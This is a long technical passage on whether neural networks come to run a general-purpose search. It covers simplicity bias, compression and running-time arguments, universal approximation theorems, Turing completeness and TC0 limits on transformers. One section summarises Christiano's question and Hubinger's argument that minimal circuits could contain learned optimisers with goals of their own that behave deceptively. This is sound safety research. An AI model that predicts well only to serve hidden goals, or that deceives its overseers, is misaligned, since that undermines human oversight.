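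Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, returned to functions of seven inputs to test whether the bias towards simple functions affects performance. They used networks in which the bias weakens as the initial weights become more widely spread. They trained networks with a strong or a weakened bias on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested them on the other 64. When the correct function was simple, the strongly biased networks made far fewer errors. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. A learner that picked at random among the $2^{64}$ functions consistent with the training data did no better than chance.

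The explanation is that the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, while in the strongly biased networks the probability of each function falls roughly as $2^{-K}$. The two cancel, so every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If each function's probability fell only as $2^{-0.8K}$, the total would grow as $2^{0.2K}$, and functions of complexity 100 would together be about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 50. In the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one, but the complex functions were so numerous that together they had most of the probability.

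### Whether this is the right kind of simplicity

These experiments measured $K$ as Lempel-Ziv complexity. If $K$ were program length, a bias of $2^{-K}$ would strongly favour compression, because each extra ten bits would make a solution about 1,000 times less likely. But Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the two measures can differ. A short program can generate the digits of π, yet their measured complexity is high because a compression algorithm cannot detect the pattern. The researchers also expect that networks will not learn to predict a good pseudorandom number generator, although its code may be short.

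A search program can also combine short code with irregular output. Opening one wall in a large maze can change the whole shortest route, so a compression algorithm may fail to compress a table of mazes and their shortest routes, even though a few lines of code would generate it. A bias towards functions with visibly regular outputs might not help such a program.

The theory behind the experiments leaves the same gap. It gives an upper limit on a function's probability,

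$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. A complex function therefore can't be common, but a simple function can be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite results showing that randomly sampled outputs usually lie close to the limit. That concerns the functions that typically turn up, and leaves room for a particular short program to fill very little of weight space.

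On the other side, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their networks did better than guessing on certain non-random functions with the highest possible Lempel-Ziv score. They take this as a sign that the bias tracks something deeper than Lempel-Ziv complexity. Even so, the small networks could not have shown a preference for search. A complete table of answers for seven binary inputs takes only 128 bits, so a program the size of the 1,600-bit maze solver could not have compressed it.

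The simplest solution may be a shallow one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features could each predict the correct label. They counted a feature as simpler if the boundary between the two classes needed fewer straight pieces. In one dataset, each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough for perfect accuracy. The first feature needed only one straight piece, while each of the other 49 needed four because the two classes alternated across five bands.

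Trained networks used only the first feature. Their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters shuffled that feature among the examples, but did not change when they shuffled all 49 others. Networks trained on pictures of a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck also relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle.

In another version, Shah and colleagues blurred the simple feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while the other features still gave 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a general definition of this effect and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

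These results are consistent with a preference for short programs, since a single straight boundary also has a shorter description than a set of bands. But they undermine the inference that a simple solution will be a general one. If the exit is usually in the top right corner of the training mazes, a network might learn to head up and to the right and never learn to find routes, even if finding routes would score higher.

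### The cost of running a search

Critics of the compression argument objected in 2022 that the shortest program can run for as long as it needs, while a network's architecture limits its computation. The architecture might allow 50 sequential steps, with 100 million multiplications in each step and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Gradient descent searches for the weights that work best within those limits, and an approximate answer is enough.

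Search uses up part of a network's limited computation. A 50-layer chess network could use all its layers to judge the current position, or examine ten positions in turn, using five layers for each. If a five-layer judgement is poor, looking at more positions may not make up for it. The critics argued that gradient descent doesn't favour short programs strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage. The most common explicit penalty, weight decay, adds a multiple of $\sum_i \theta_i^2$ to the loss. This discourages large weights, which isn't the same as discouraging long programs.

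The critics allowed an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as moving through randomised mazes. There, no shortcut works better than search, so even a mild preference for simplicity could be enough to favour search. They also limited the objection to systems that compare candidates, which leaves open whether training produces controllers that represent a goal and steer towards it.

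Loops are a further problem for the argument from compression. The code for a search is short largely because the same few lines run many times. An ordinary feedforward network uses each weight once per forward pass, so every repetition needs its own layers with their own weights, and gradient descent has to learn each copy separately.

This reverses the result for the long maze. A breadth-first search that advances one cell per pass needs at least 2,000 passes to get through 2,000 junctions. If each pass needs its own weights, and those weights take up more than one bit, the unrolled search is longer than the stored route. A longer maze doesn't change this, because both descriptions grow with it. An algorithm that doubles the distance it covers on each pass could cross 2,000 cells in 11 passes, but each pass would have to track connections between all pairs of cells, which takes much more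 computation.

Some architectures avoid part of this copying. An image network can apply the same weights at every location, so it doesn't need a separate copy of a rule for each part of the maze, but it still needs one for each pass. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but it does so in parallel within a layer, so no position can use another's result from the same layer. Recurrent networks like DT-Net reuse weights in sequence, and so does a language model when it writes out its reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues predicted that being able to store and recall intermediate results would favour optimisers, because it gives the network more time to compute.

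### Search without listing every plan

Defenders of the compression argument replied that the objection assumes an inefficient search that generates complete plans and tests them one by one. They define general-purpose search more broadly, as any process that accepts a problem or goal from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well. For example, people planning a trip to the shops find a free hour, then choose a shop near where they will be, and leave details such as the exact route for later, rather than imagining thousands of complete trips.

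This kind of planning saves computation in two ways. It divides a problem into subproblems, so someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle can first work out how to reach Sacramento. It also uses heuristics, which the planner can derive by temporarily ignoring some of the constraints on a solution. If you ignore the walls of a maze, for example, the shortest route to the exit is a straight line, and the length of that line is a rough guide to which passages to try first.

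The A* algorithm (pronounced "A star") always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. On a large open grid with a target 50 cells due east, breadth-first search visits about 5,000 cells to reach the target. A*, using straight-line distance as its estimate, needs to visit only the 51 cells along the line.

The defenders add that such heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is useful for road trips between almost any two cities, so one set of heuristics can serve many goals. Subproblems are also search problems, and a single procedure that accepts any goal can solve them all. On this view, a preference for compact solutions favours a reusable search over a separate planner for each goal.

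The two sides partly disagree about what "search" covers. The critics counted A* as a clear case of search, but thought that a person who weighs a few dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on abstraction and analogy is barely searching. They also pointed to Gauss–Jordan elimination, a fixed sequence of steps that solves systems of linear equations without trying candidate solutions. It handles a wide range of problems, so the broad definition seems to include it, but it would not count as an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

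The reply shows that search can take much less computation than enumeration, but A* still has to work in sequence, with one round for each cell it visits. A* also doesn't help much in the one case that the critics conceded, a random maze full of detours. Straight-line distance often leads it into a dead end there, and it may have to explore nearly as much as breadth-first search does.

In its strong form, the compression argument is that training favours the shortest program and that this program will be a search. This fails for ordinary feedforward networks because they can't store a loop compactly, and their measured bias is towards regular outputs and easily separated features. A weaker form is still plausible, in which compression favours a general procedure over a long list of responses when a network can reuse its weights over many steps and no shallow rule fits the data. That procedure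 might compare alternatives, or it might be closer to the local rule that DT-Net applies repeatedly.

### Penalties on length and penalties on time

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of the objection in 2019. They hypothesised that penalising description length would favour optimisers, while penalising running time would disfavour them. A network that must answer quickly does better if training has already worked out good heuristics and stored them. An ordinary forward pass limits running time but doesn't penalise time used within that limit, so training doesn't reward a network for finishing in 20 of its 50 layers.

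They also offered a speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimiser. A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of simple logic gates with no loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

The idea grew out of a question that Christiano (2018) posed in *Open question*. Christiano was worried about predictors that have goals of their own and predict well only because doing so serves those goals, and asked whether the smallest circuit for a problem could be one of them. Intuitively it could not, because if part of the circuit works out whether to predict well and the answer is always "yes", a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict well. Christiano noted that this would be hard to prove, because the reasoning might be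 so scrambled with the rest of the circuit that no efficient method could separate them.

Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that small circuits might not be safe. In the paper's example, the input for each problem is a set of labelled images and a new image to classify. A table of answers grows with every problem added, whereas a learning algorithm stays about the same size. With enough problems, the smallest circuit should therefore contain a learning algorithm, which searches for a good classifier and then runs it. The whole collection can count as one task, with the input determining which problem to solve. If the search finds a policy that behaves deceptively for one of the problems, the smallest circuit for the whole task would sometimes produce deceptive behaviour.

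The proof is conditional, and commenters on the post questioned its main premise. One asked why the fastest program would search for a good policy when it could already contain that policy, check which problem it faced and go straight to the right response. On this view, people use machine learning because they don't know the answer in advance, not because learning is the quickest way to produce it. Another noticed that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. It shows that a problem with the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks carries over to the smallest circuit for a single task, so the claim that small circuits search needs separate support.

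Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. No table can cover every such function, and it is hard to see what would be faster than a method like gradient descent. In a smaller version of the task, a program is given 1,024 values that fall and then rise. It can compare two neighbours in the middle, discard the half that lies uphill and repeat, finding the minimum in ten comparisons. The commenter accepted that a table would fail on unlimited inputs but still expected good heuristics to beat learning in most cases. However, the halving method is a very fast search, so a penalty on running time does not rule out search where the answers are too varied to store.

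## The universal approximation theorems

The arguments from varied tasks and from compression both assume that some setting of a network's weights encodes a search. People who defend this assumption often cite the universal approximation theorems, which are results, mostly from 1989 onwards, about how closely networks can match arbitrary functions. A function specifies only which output goes with which input. A search is one way of working out the output, and there are usually others, so a network may match the function without searching.

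### What the theorem guarantees

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units. For an input $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, it computes

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Here $w_j$ holds the input weights of unit $j$, $b_j$ is its bias (a constant), $a_j$ is its output weight, and $\sigma$ is the activation function, the non-linear function that every unit applies.

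The best-known version of the theorem is as follows. Let $\sigma$ be continuous and not a polynomial, let $K$ be a compact set of inputs, and let $f$ be a continuous function on $K$. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there are a number of units $m$ and values for all the weights and biases such that

$$|F(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in } K.$$

A compact set is bounded and includes its edges. One example is the set of all pictures whose pixels have a brightness from 0 to 1. A continuous function has no jumps. The error bound is uniform, meaning it holds at every input, not just on average.

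The choice of $m$ depends on the function and the error, so the theorem doesn't describe a single network that can approximate every function. A harder function or a smaller error may need a larger network, and there is no limit on how large the network or its weights may have to be.

### Who proved it

A network of threshold units with no hidden layer can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, because no straight line separates the two inputs that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) shows that a hidden layer of two units solves the problem. By the late 1980s, networks with hidden layers were doing well on many practical tasks, and mathematicians wanted to know whether this success reflected a general ability or a lucky choice of problems.

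Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the theorem for continuous sigmoidal activations, which approach 0 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones. The proof is by contradiction. If some continuous function could not be approximated, it would be possible to assign positive and negative weights to regions of the input space, not all zero, so that the weighted outputs of every possible unit summed to zero. A sigmoid approaches a step function as it is made steeper, so the total weight on either side of any flat boundary would also be zero. Cybenko showed that the weights must then be zero everywhere, which is a contradiction. The proof shows that a suitable network exists but does not give a way to build it.

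Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved the same result in a different way in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. Their activation functions had to rise from 0 to 1 without ever falling, but could have jumps. They also extended the result to approximating functions with jumps, using a weaker measure of error. Ken-ichi Funahashi published a third proof in the same year.

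These proofs all relied on the shape of the activation. Hornik (1991) showed in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* that any continuous, bounded, nonconstant activation works, and concluded that the networks' power came from their layered architecture.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, is now a standard activation function, and it is unbounded. However, the difference between two ReLUs can be a bounded ramp, and Hornik pointed out that one such bounded combination is enough for universal approximation.

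Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, among activations without too many jumps, exactly the non-polynomial ones allow universal approximation. Polynomials fail because adding them doesn't raise their degree. If $\sigma(z) = z^2$, each unit computes a quadratic function, and adding quadratics only ever gives another quadratic, however many units there are. For a smooth activation that isn't a polynomial, their proof takes two units with almost the same weights and divides the difference between their outputs by the difference in weights. This approximates a derivative of $\sigma$, and derivatives of higher and higher order supply every power of $x$. Weighted sums of these powers give any polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function. Dividing by a tiny difference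 requires huge output weights that almost cancel. The theorem allows such weights, but they would be awkward to train.

The biases matter too, as Leshno and colleagues show with the example $\sigma(z) = \sin z$. Without biases, every such network computes a function whose value at $-x$ is minus its value at $x$, so none can approximate the cosine. A single unit with a bias computes the cosine exactly, since $\sin(x + \pi/2) = \cos x$.

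### Building an approximation by hand

With ReLU units and a single input, a suitable network is easy to write down. Mark grid points $t_0, t_1, \dots$ a distance $h$ apart. Three units make a tent:

$$T_j(x) = \frac{\sigma(x - t_{j-1}) - 2\sigma(x - t_j) + \sigma(x - t_{j+1})}{h}.$$

All three units are off to the left of $t_{j-1}$, so the tent is zero there. The first unit switches on at $t_{j-1}$, and the tent rises to a height of 1 at $t_j$. The second unit then switches on and reverses the slope, so the tent falls to zero at $t_{j+1}$, where the third unit switches on and keeps it at zero.

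To approximate $f$, multiply each tent by the value of $f$ at its peak and add them all up:

$$F(x) = \sum_j f(t_j)\,T_j(x).$$

At each grid point exactly one tent is non-zero, so $F$ equals $f$ there, and between grid points $F$ is a straight line. Any curve made of straight pieces is a sum of tents in this way, and with enough pieces such a curve can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded interval.

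For $f(x) = x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, divide the interval into $m$ equal pieces, so that $h = 1/m$. On the piece from $t$ to $t + h$, the straight line lies above the curve by

$$(x - t)(t + h - x),$$

which is largest in the middle, where it equals $h^2/4$. The maximum error is therefore $1/(4m^2)$. Ten pieces give 0.0025 and a hundred give 0.000025.

Neighbouring tents bend at the same points, so they can share units. Ten units are enough for the ten pieces:

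$$F(x) = 0.1\,\sigma(x) + 0.2\sum_{j=1}^{9}\sigma\!\left(x - \tfrac{j}{10}\right).$$

The number of units needed depends on the activation function. Mukherjee and Talukdar prove a simple version of the theorem with step functions. Their construction uses about $C/\varepsilon$ units to approximate a function whose slope never exceeds $C$ to within an error of $\varepsilon$. The slope of $x^2$ reaches 2 on this interval, so an error of 0.0025 requires about 800 units with this construction.

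The ten-unit network's weights encode the squares of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and it draws straight lines between them. It is in effect a short table with interpolation, and it never multiplies $x$ by itself. The theorem guarantees nothing about inputs outside $K$. Above the interval, the network continues its last line, so it gives 2.9 for the square of 2 and 18.1 for the square of 10. It gives 0 for the square of any negative number.

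### The cost of a grid

With $d$ inputs, the same method needs a $d$-dimensional grid. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar, a network built from cells of side $\delta$ needs roughly $(1/\delta)^d$ units. If each input is divided into ten, the network needs about 10 units for one input, 100 for two and $10^{100}$ for a picture of 100 pixels. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

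Some functions escape this growth. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, described one such class by breaking a function down into waves. Let $\hat f(\omega)$ be the amount of the wave with frequency $\omega$ in $f$, and let

$$C_f = \int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega.$$

This number is large if the function contains a lot of rapid oscillation. If it is finite, then for every $n$ there is a network with $n$ sigmoidal units whose mean squared error, over inputs within a distance $r$ of the origin, is at most

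$$\frac{(2rC_f)^2}{n}.$$

For example, if $r = 1$ and $C_f = 5$, then 10,000 units bring the mean squared error down to 0.01, so a typical error is about 0.1. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula. Barron's proof represents the function as an average over infinitely many units and then draws $n$ of them at random. The error shrinks as $n$ grows, just as an opinion poll becomes more precise with a larger sample, regardless of the country's size.

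The advantage comes from adapting the units to the function. Barron also considered methods that fix $n$ building blocks in advance and adjust only how much of each to use. For functions of $d$ inputs, the squared error of these methods can't shrink faster than about $(1/n)^{2/d}$ in the worst case. With 100 inputs, halving that bound would take $2^{50}$ (about a million billion) times as many building blocks, whereas the bound for adaptable units halves when their number doubles.

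However, $C_f$ may itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the usual kinds of smoothness don't prevent this. Barron lists many functions for which $C_f$ stays moderate, and argues that these may well include functions built up from simple parts, as those in science and engineering often are. But $C_f$ may not stay moderate for the function that maps a problem to its best solution. If a small change in the problem can change the whole solution, as opening one wall in a maze can, $C_f$ is likely to be large.

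Depth can also reduce the number of units a network needs. Two ReLU units can compute a tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. If a second layer applies the same tent to the result, the graph has two peaks, and a third layer gives four. After 20 layers, with 40 units in all, the graph is a zigzag of $2^{20}$ straight pieces, a little over a million. A network with a single hidden layer needs over a million units to compute the same zigzag, because each ReLU adds at most one bend.

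Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016) turned this idea into a theorem about approximation. For every whole number $k$, there is a function that a ReLU network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ units computes exactly, while every ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and at most $2^k$ units has an average error of at least 1/64. For $k = 20$, the deep network needs only 24,012 units, while a 20-layer network with a million units still has at least that error, because adding layers multiplies the number of oscillations and adding units to a layer increases it only slowly.

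Telgarsky's deep network repeats the same layers, so it has only $4 + d$ distinct parameters, and a network that could reuse its weights would need to store very few of them to compute this function. Search algorithms also repeat a short step many times, so the theorem makes it plausible that deep networks can represent some searches with far fewer units than shallow ones. But Telgarsky chose the functions in the theorem because they oscillate rapidly, and the theorem doesn't show that a function for finding routes through mazes, for example, is of this kind.

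### Transformers and recent results

The classical theorems concern networks with a fixed list of inputs. Transformers work on sequences, and because they share their weights across tokens, it was not obvious that they would be universal. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved that they are. Without information about position, a transformer can only compute functions for which reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way, but it can approximate any continuous function of this kind on a compact set. Adding a code for position to each token removes the restriction.

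The proof in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2020) first replaces the target with a function that is constant on each cell of a fine grid. Attention layers then compute what Yun and colleagues call a contextual mapping, which gives each token a code that depends on the whole sequence, so "bank" gets different codes in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. The feedforward layers turn each code into the required output. This is again a table with an entry for every cell. For a sequence of ten tokens with ten numbers each, dividing each number's range into tenths already gives $10^{100}$ cells.

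Later papers have shown that universality requires little of the transformer architecture. According to *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025), one attention layer and a simple feedforward network are enough under suitable conditions. *A unified framework for establishing the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (2025) aims to provide a general method for proving universality across many variants. It lists earlier proofs for transformers in which each token attends to only some of the others, and for Linformer and Performer, two designs that reduce the computation attention requires. Universality is evidently a weak requirement that almost every sensible architecture meets, so it can't help us tell which architectures are more likely to learn a search.

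*A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, by Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, proves that one fixed recurrent network can approximate any computable function to any precision, as long as its initial input includes an encoding of the function. Approximating a new function therefore takes a new input rather than new weights, as in the classical theorem, much as a computer runs a new program without new hardware. This is closer to a claim about algorithms, because a recurrent network can repeat a step as often as the program requires. But the program has to be supplied in the input, whereas the debate about learned optimisers is about whether training would put one into the weights.

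*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) uses complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to examine the size of approximating networks. For learned optimisers, size is a more useful question than universality, because a search that needs an impossibly large network can be neither dangerous nor helpful.

### Best answers can jump

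The version of the theorem for continuous functions doesn't directly apply to many search problems, because the best answer can change abruptly when the problem changes slightly. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor at position $x$, between 0 and 1, with an exit at each end. The nearest exit is at 0 if $x$ is below one half and at 1 if it is above. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can't reproduce this jump. Its outputs just left and just right of the middle are almost the same, but the correct outputs are 0 and 1, so however many units it has, it must be wrong by about one half or more somewhere near the middle. Hornik gives essentially this example of a function that no continuous network can approximate uniformly.

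Other versions of the theorem allow for jumps by tolerating a few errors. Two ReLU units can make a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 between $x = 0.495$ and $x = 0.505$:

$$F(x) = \frac{\sigma(x - 0.495) - \sigma(x - 0.505)}{0.01}.$$

This is exactly right along 99% of the corridor, and its average error is 0.0025. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved that a similar approximation exists for any measurable function, a class that includes practically everything anyone would want to compute. For any probability distribution over the inputs and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some network has an error greater than $\varepsilon$ with a probability below $\varepsilon$. Hornik's 1991 paper gives versions for average errors, including the mean squared error. Cybenko proved a version for classification, where the network has to identify which of several regions an input belongs to.

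The remaining errors hardly matter for the robot if it rounds the network's output to the nearest exit. It then chooses the nearer exit everywhere except at the exact midpoint, where both are equally good. If the network's ramp were slightly off centre, the robot might choose the wrong exit at $x = 0.501$, but it would travel only 0.002 farther. Without the rounding, an output of 0.5, the average of two good answers, would send the robot to the middle of the corridor, where there is no exit.

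The score of the best answer is easier to approximate than the answer itself. The distance to the nearest exit is $\min(x, 1 - x)$, which has a corner in the middle but no jump. More generally, the highest score varies continuously with the problem if there are finitely many options and each option's score varies continuously. A network can therefore estimate each option's score to within any chosen error, and a final step can pick the option with the highest estimate. Many game-playing systems choose moves this way. However, picking the largest of a few stored estimates is far less than a search through possible plans, and the theorem gives no reason to think the network computes the estimates by searching.

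A low average error also depends on the distribution of inputs. Cybenko notes that the classification result makes the misclassified region as small as desired but doesn't control where it is. If a network makes all its errors in mazes that are rare in training, its average training error will be tiny, but it could fail most of the time in a new setting where such mazes are common.

### A table is as good as a search

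Many search problems have a finite number of possible inputs, and for these, jumps in the target function don't prevent approximation. For example, a maze with a fixed start and finish and 100 cells, each open or blocked, has $2^{100}$ possible layouts, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. For each layout, a network might have to output whether any route leads from start to finish, or which way to go first.

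Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved that a network with $n$ hidden units can match any function exactly at $n$ chosen inputs. The method is to list the answers. For the maze, read each layout as a binary number with 100 digits, and arrange the layouts in numerical order. Give each layout a threshold unit that switches on when the number reaches that layout's place in the order. If $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the correct answers in that order, the output weight of unit $j$ is $y_j - y_{j-1}$ (with $y_0 = 0$). When the network receives the fifth layout, the first five units are on, and their contributions add up to

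$$y_1 + (y_2 - y_1) + (y_3 - y_2) + (y_4 - y_3) + (y_5 - y_4) = y_5.$$

This network answers every maze perfectly without searching for a route. Someone would have had to solve all the mazes first to set its weights. A breadth-first search gives the same answers by visiting at most 100 cells. Both satisfy the theorem, so the theorem isn't evidence that a network with perfect answers contains a search.

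Nobody could build the table, because even with one weight per layout it would need as many weights as a billion billion networks of a trillion weights each. The word "universal" is therefore misleading for a network of realistic size. There are $2^{2^{100}}$ ways to assign a yes or no to every layout, but a network with a trillion 16-bit weights has at most $2^{1.6 \times 10^{13}}$ different settings, so it can represent almost none of these assignments.

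A network that solves all the mazes therefore has to exploit some structure in them, but it need not search. Suppose the task were to report whether the number of open cells is odd. The answer also depends on all 100 cells, and a table would again need $2^{100}$ entries, but 100 threshold units are enough. The first switches on if at least one cell is open, the second if at least two are, and so on, with output weights that alternate between $+1$ and $-1$. If seven cells are open, the first seven units are on and their contributions add up to 1. If eight are open, they add up to 0. This network is correct on all $2^{100}$ layouts without comparing any alternatives. Ruling out the table therefore doesn't settle whether a network will search or use compact rules, and the arguments about compression and the amount of computation are more relevant to that question than universal approximation.

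### From functions to algorithms

The difference between a function and an algorithm came up in an exchange on an AI safety forum. An introduction to learned optimisers had argued that, since neural networks are universal function approximators, some of them will implement specific search algorithms. A reader objected that a big enough look-up table can also approximate any function and does no searching. The reader added that AlphaGo and its successor MuZero search because their programmers gave them a tree search. Without it, the reader said, they might not search, although recurrence might be enough for search to emerge. The introduction's writer agreed that the theorem was no evidence that some weights implement an algorithm, because its proof relies on brute force, using very large networks. The revised introduction claimed only that there is a problem to the extent that some sets of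 weights implement search.

The reader was right about the inference but went too far in suggesting that a feedforward network with fixed weights is not importantly different from a table. For example, the halving method for finding the lowest of 1,024 values needs only ten comparisons, and a network could use a few layers for each. Its weights would be fixed and its depth limited, but it would still narrow down the candidates for each new list, which a table does not do.

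In another discussion on the same forum, one person said the theorem shows that a large enough network can approximate any algorithm. Someone replied that it shows much less than most people think, because it covers only a bounded set of inputs. This seriously limits what the theorem can tell us about algorithms, since breadth-first search works in a maze of any size, while a theorem about networks with 100 inputs doesn't apply to a maze with 121 cells. The maze-solver DT-Net can handle mazes far larger than those in its training data. This is the kind of behaviour that makes an algorithm interesting, and universal approximation doesn't help explain it.

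The theorems also don't address training. Leshno and colleagues state that their paper does not concern learning. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White concluded that when a network fails at a task, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units or the lack of a definite relationship between inputs and correct outputs. Learning can be inadequate even when a small, accurate network exists. Barron showed that training could add units one at a time and still achieve the bound on error, which makes the problem easier. But he knew of no method guaranteed to find accurate weights in a reasonable time as the number of inputs grows. Gradient descent has no such guarantee either, and on some search problems it fails even when suitable weights exist.

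These results better support the claim that networks can represent search if we apply them to one step of an algorithm instead of its final answer. At each step of a breadth-first search, a cell gets a mark if it is open and one of its neighbours already has a mark. This depends on six bits per cell: whether the cell is open, whether it already has a mark, and whether each of its four neighbours has one. Six bits have 64 combinations, so 64 hidden units can store the rule exactly. With 100 cells and at most 100 steps, that makes 640,000 units instead of $2^{100}$, and the layers carry out the marking stage of the search one step at a time. Mathematicians have since proved a much more general result, which converts any digital circuit into a network that reproduces it exactly, with a size that scales with the circuit's. Their examples include algorithms for finding shortest paths.

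## Networks constructed to run a search algorithm

A network that performs each step of a breadth-first search in its own layers needs more layers for a longer route, but a short program can find a route in a maze of any size, given enough time and memory. Theorists have worked out which architectures can execute such programs. They prove this by constructing suitable weights or showing that such weights exist, without training a network.

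### Memory in the digits of a number

The standard mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine. It has a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape of cells, each holding a symbol. At each step it reads the cell under its head, and a fixed table determines which symbol it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters. Turing machines can compute anything an ordinary computer can. An architecture that can simulate all of them is Turing complete, so it can run breadth-first search, A* or any other search algorithm.

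*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) proved that recurrent networks are Turing complete. Each unit in these networks repeatedly takes a weighted sum of the units' outputs and clips it to between 0 and 1, an operation written $\sigma$. Simulating a Turing machine this way is difficult because a fixed number of units must represent a tape of any length.

They solved it by storing the tape in the digits of two numbers, one for the part to the left of the head and one for the part to the right. Each number is a fraction in base 4, with the symbol nearest the head first. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, and the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1. If the symbols are 1, 0, 1, the number is

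$$q = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} + \tfrac{3}{64} = \tfrac{55}{64}.$$

A unit reads the first symbol by computing $\sigma(4q - 2)$, which here is $\sigma(1.44) = 1$. The network removes that symbol by computing $4q - 3 = 7/16$, which encodes the remaining 0, 1. It puts a 0 in front by computing $q/4 + 1/4$. The unused digits leave a gap between numbers that start with 1, which are below 1/2, and numbers that start with 3, which are at least 3/4. In binary, numbers that start with 0 and numbers that start with 1 can be arbitrarily close, as with 0.0111… and 0.1000…, so no unit with fixed weights could always tell them apart.

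About a thousand units are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program it receives as input. The 1992 construction used 1,058 units, and Siegelmann and Sontag reduced this to 886 in a 1995 journal version.

The theorem assumes unlimited precision. Each stored symbol takes two bits, so a search that keeps one symbol for each of 100 cells needs 200-bit numbers, while a 16-bit number can hold at most eight symbols. The theorem also assumes unlimited time, since the network must keep updating for as long as the program runs. If the units can output only 0 or 1, the network has a finite number of states, and Siegelmann and Sontag note that it can then simulate only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory.

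Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved a similar theorem for transformers that feed each output back in as the next input. They also assumed exact fractions of any length, and they used hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions.

Their transformer also needs a code for each token's position. Without one, its output depends only on the proportion of each symbol in the string. For example, it can't tell whether a string has an even number of a's, because "ab" and "aabb" have the same proportions.

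### The limit on a single forward pass

A language model that has to answer immediately is far from Turing complete, because it gets only one forward pass through a fixed number of layers and computes with limited precision.

The relevant class of problems, TC⁰, contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. A threshold gate can have any number of inputs, and it outputs 1 if at least a certain number of them are 1. The number of gates may grow with the input length $n$, but no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. Researchers usually also require that one simple program can write out the circuit for every $n$, which prevents anyone from building hard-to-compute answers into the circuits.

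*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that these circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that each number has at most $c \log_2 n$ bits for some constant $c$, or about $20c$ bits for a million tokens. That is enough to point to any position in the input but not to store the whole input in one number. A transformer with $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

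$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d,$$

where $d_\oplus$ is the constant depth of a circuit that adds up a list of numbers. The input length $n$ doesn't appear, so a longer input never makes the circuit deeper. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.

TC⁰ contains many useful problems, including multiplication and checking whether the number of open cells in a maze is odd. But it probably doesn't contain graph connectivity. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges, and the problem is to decide whether a route leads from one given vertex to another. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), researchers commonly conjecture that TC⁰ circuits can't solve this problem. If they're right, every transformer of fixed depth gives a wrong answer for some graph, whatever its weights.

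The limit applies only to solving the problem at every size. A fixed transformer may still be right about all graphs up to some size and most larger ones. The limit also depends on the conjecture. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that a proof that a problem lies outside TC⁰ would show that none of these transformers can solve it at every size.

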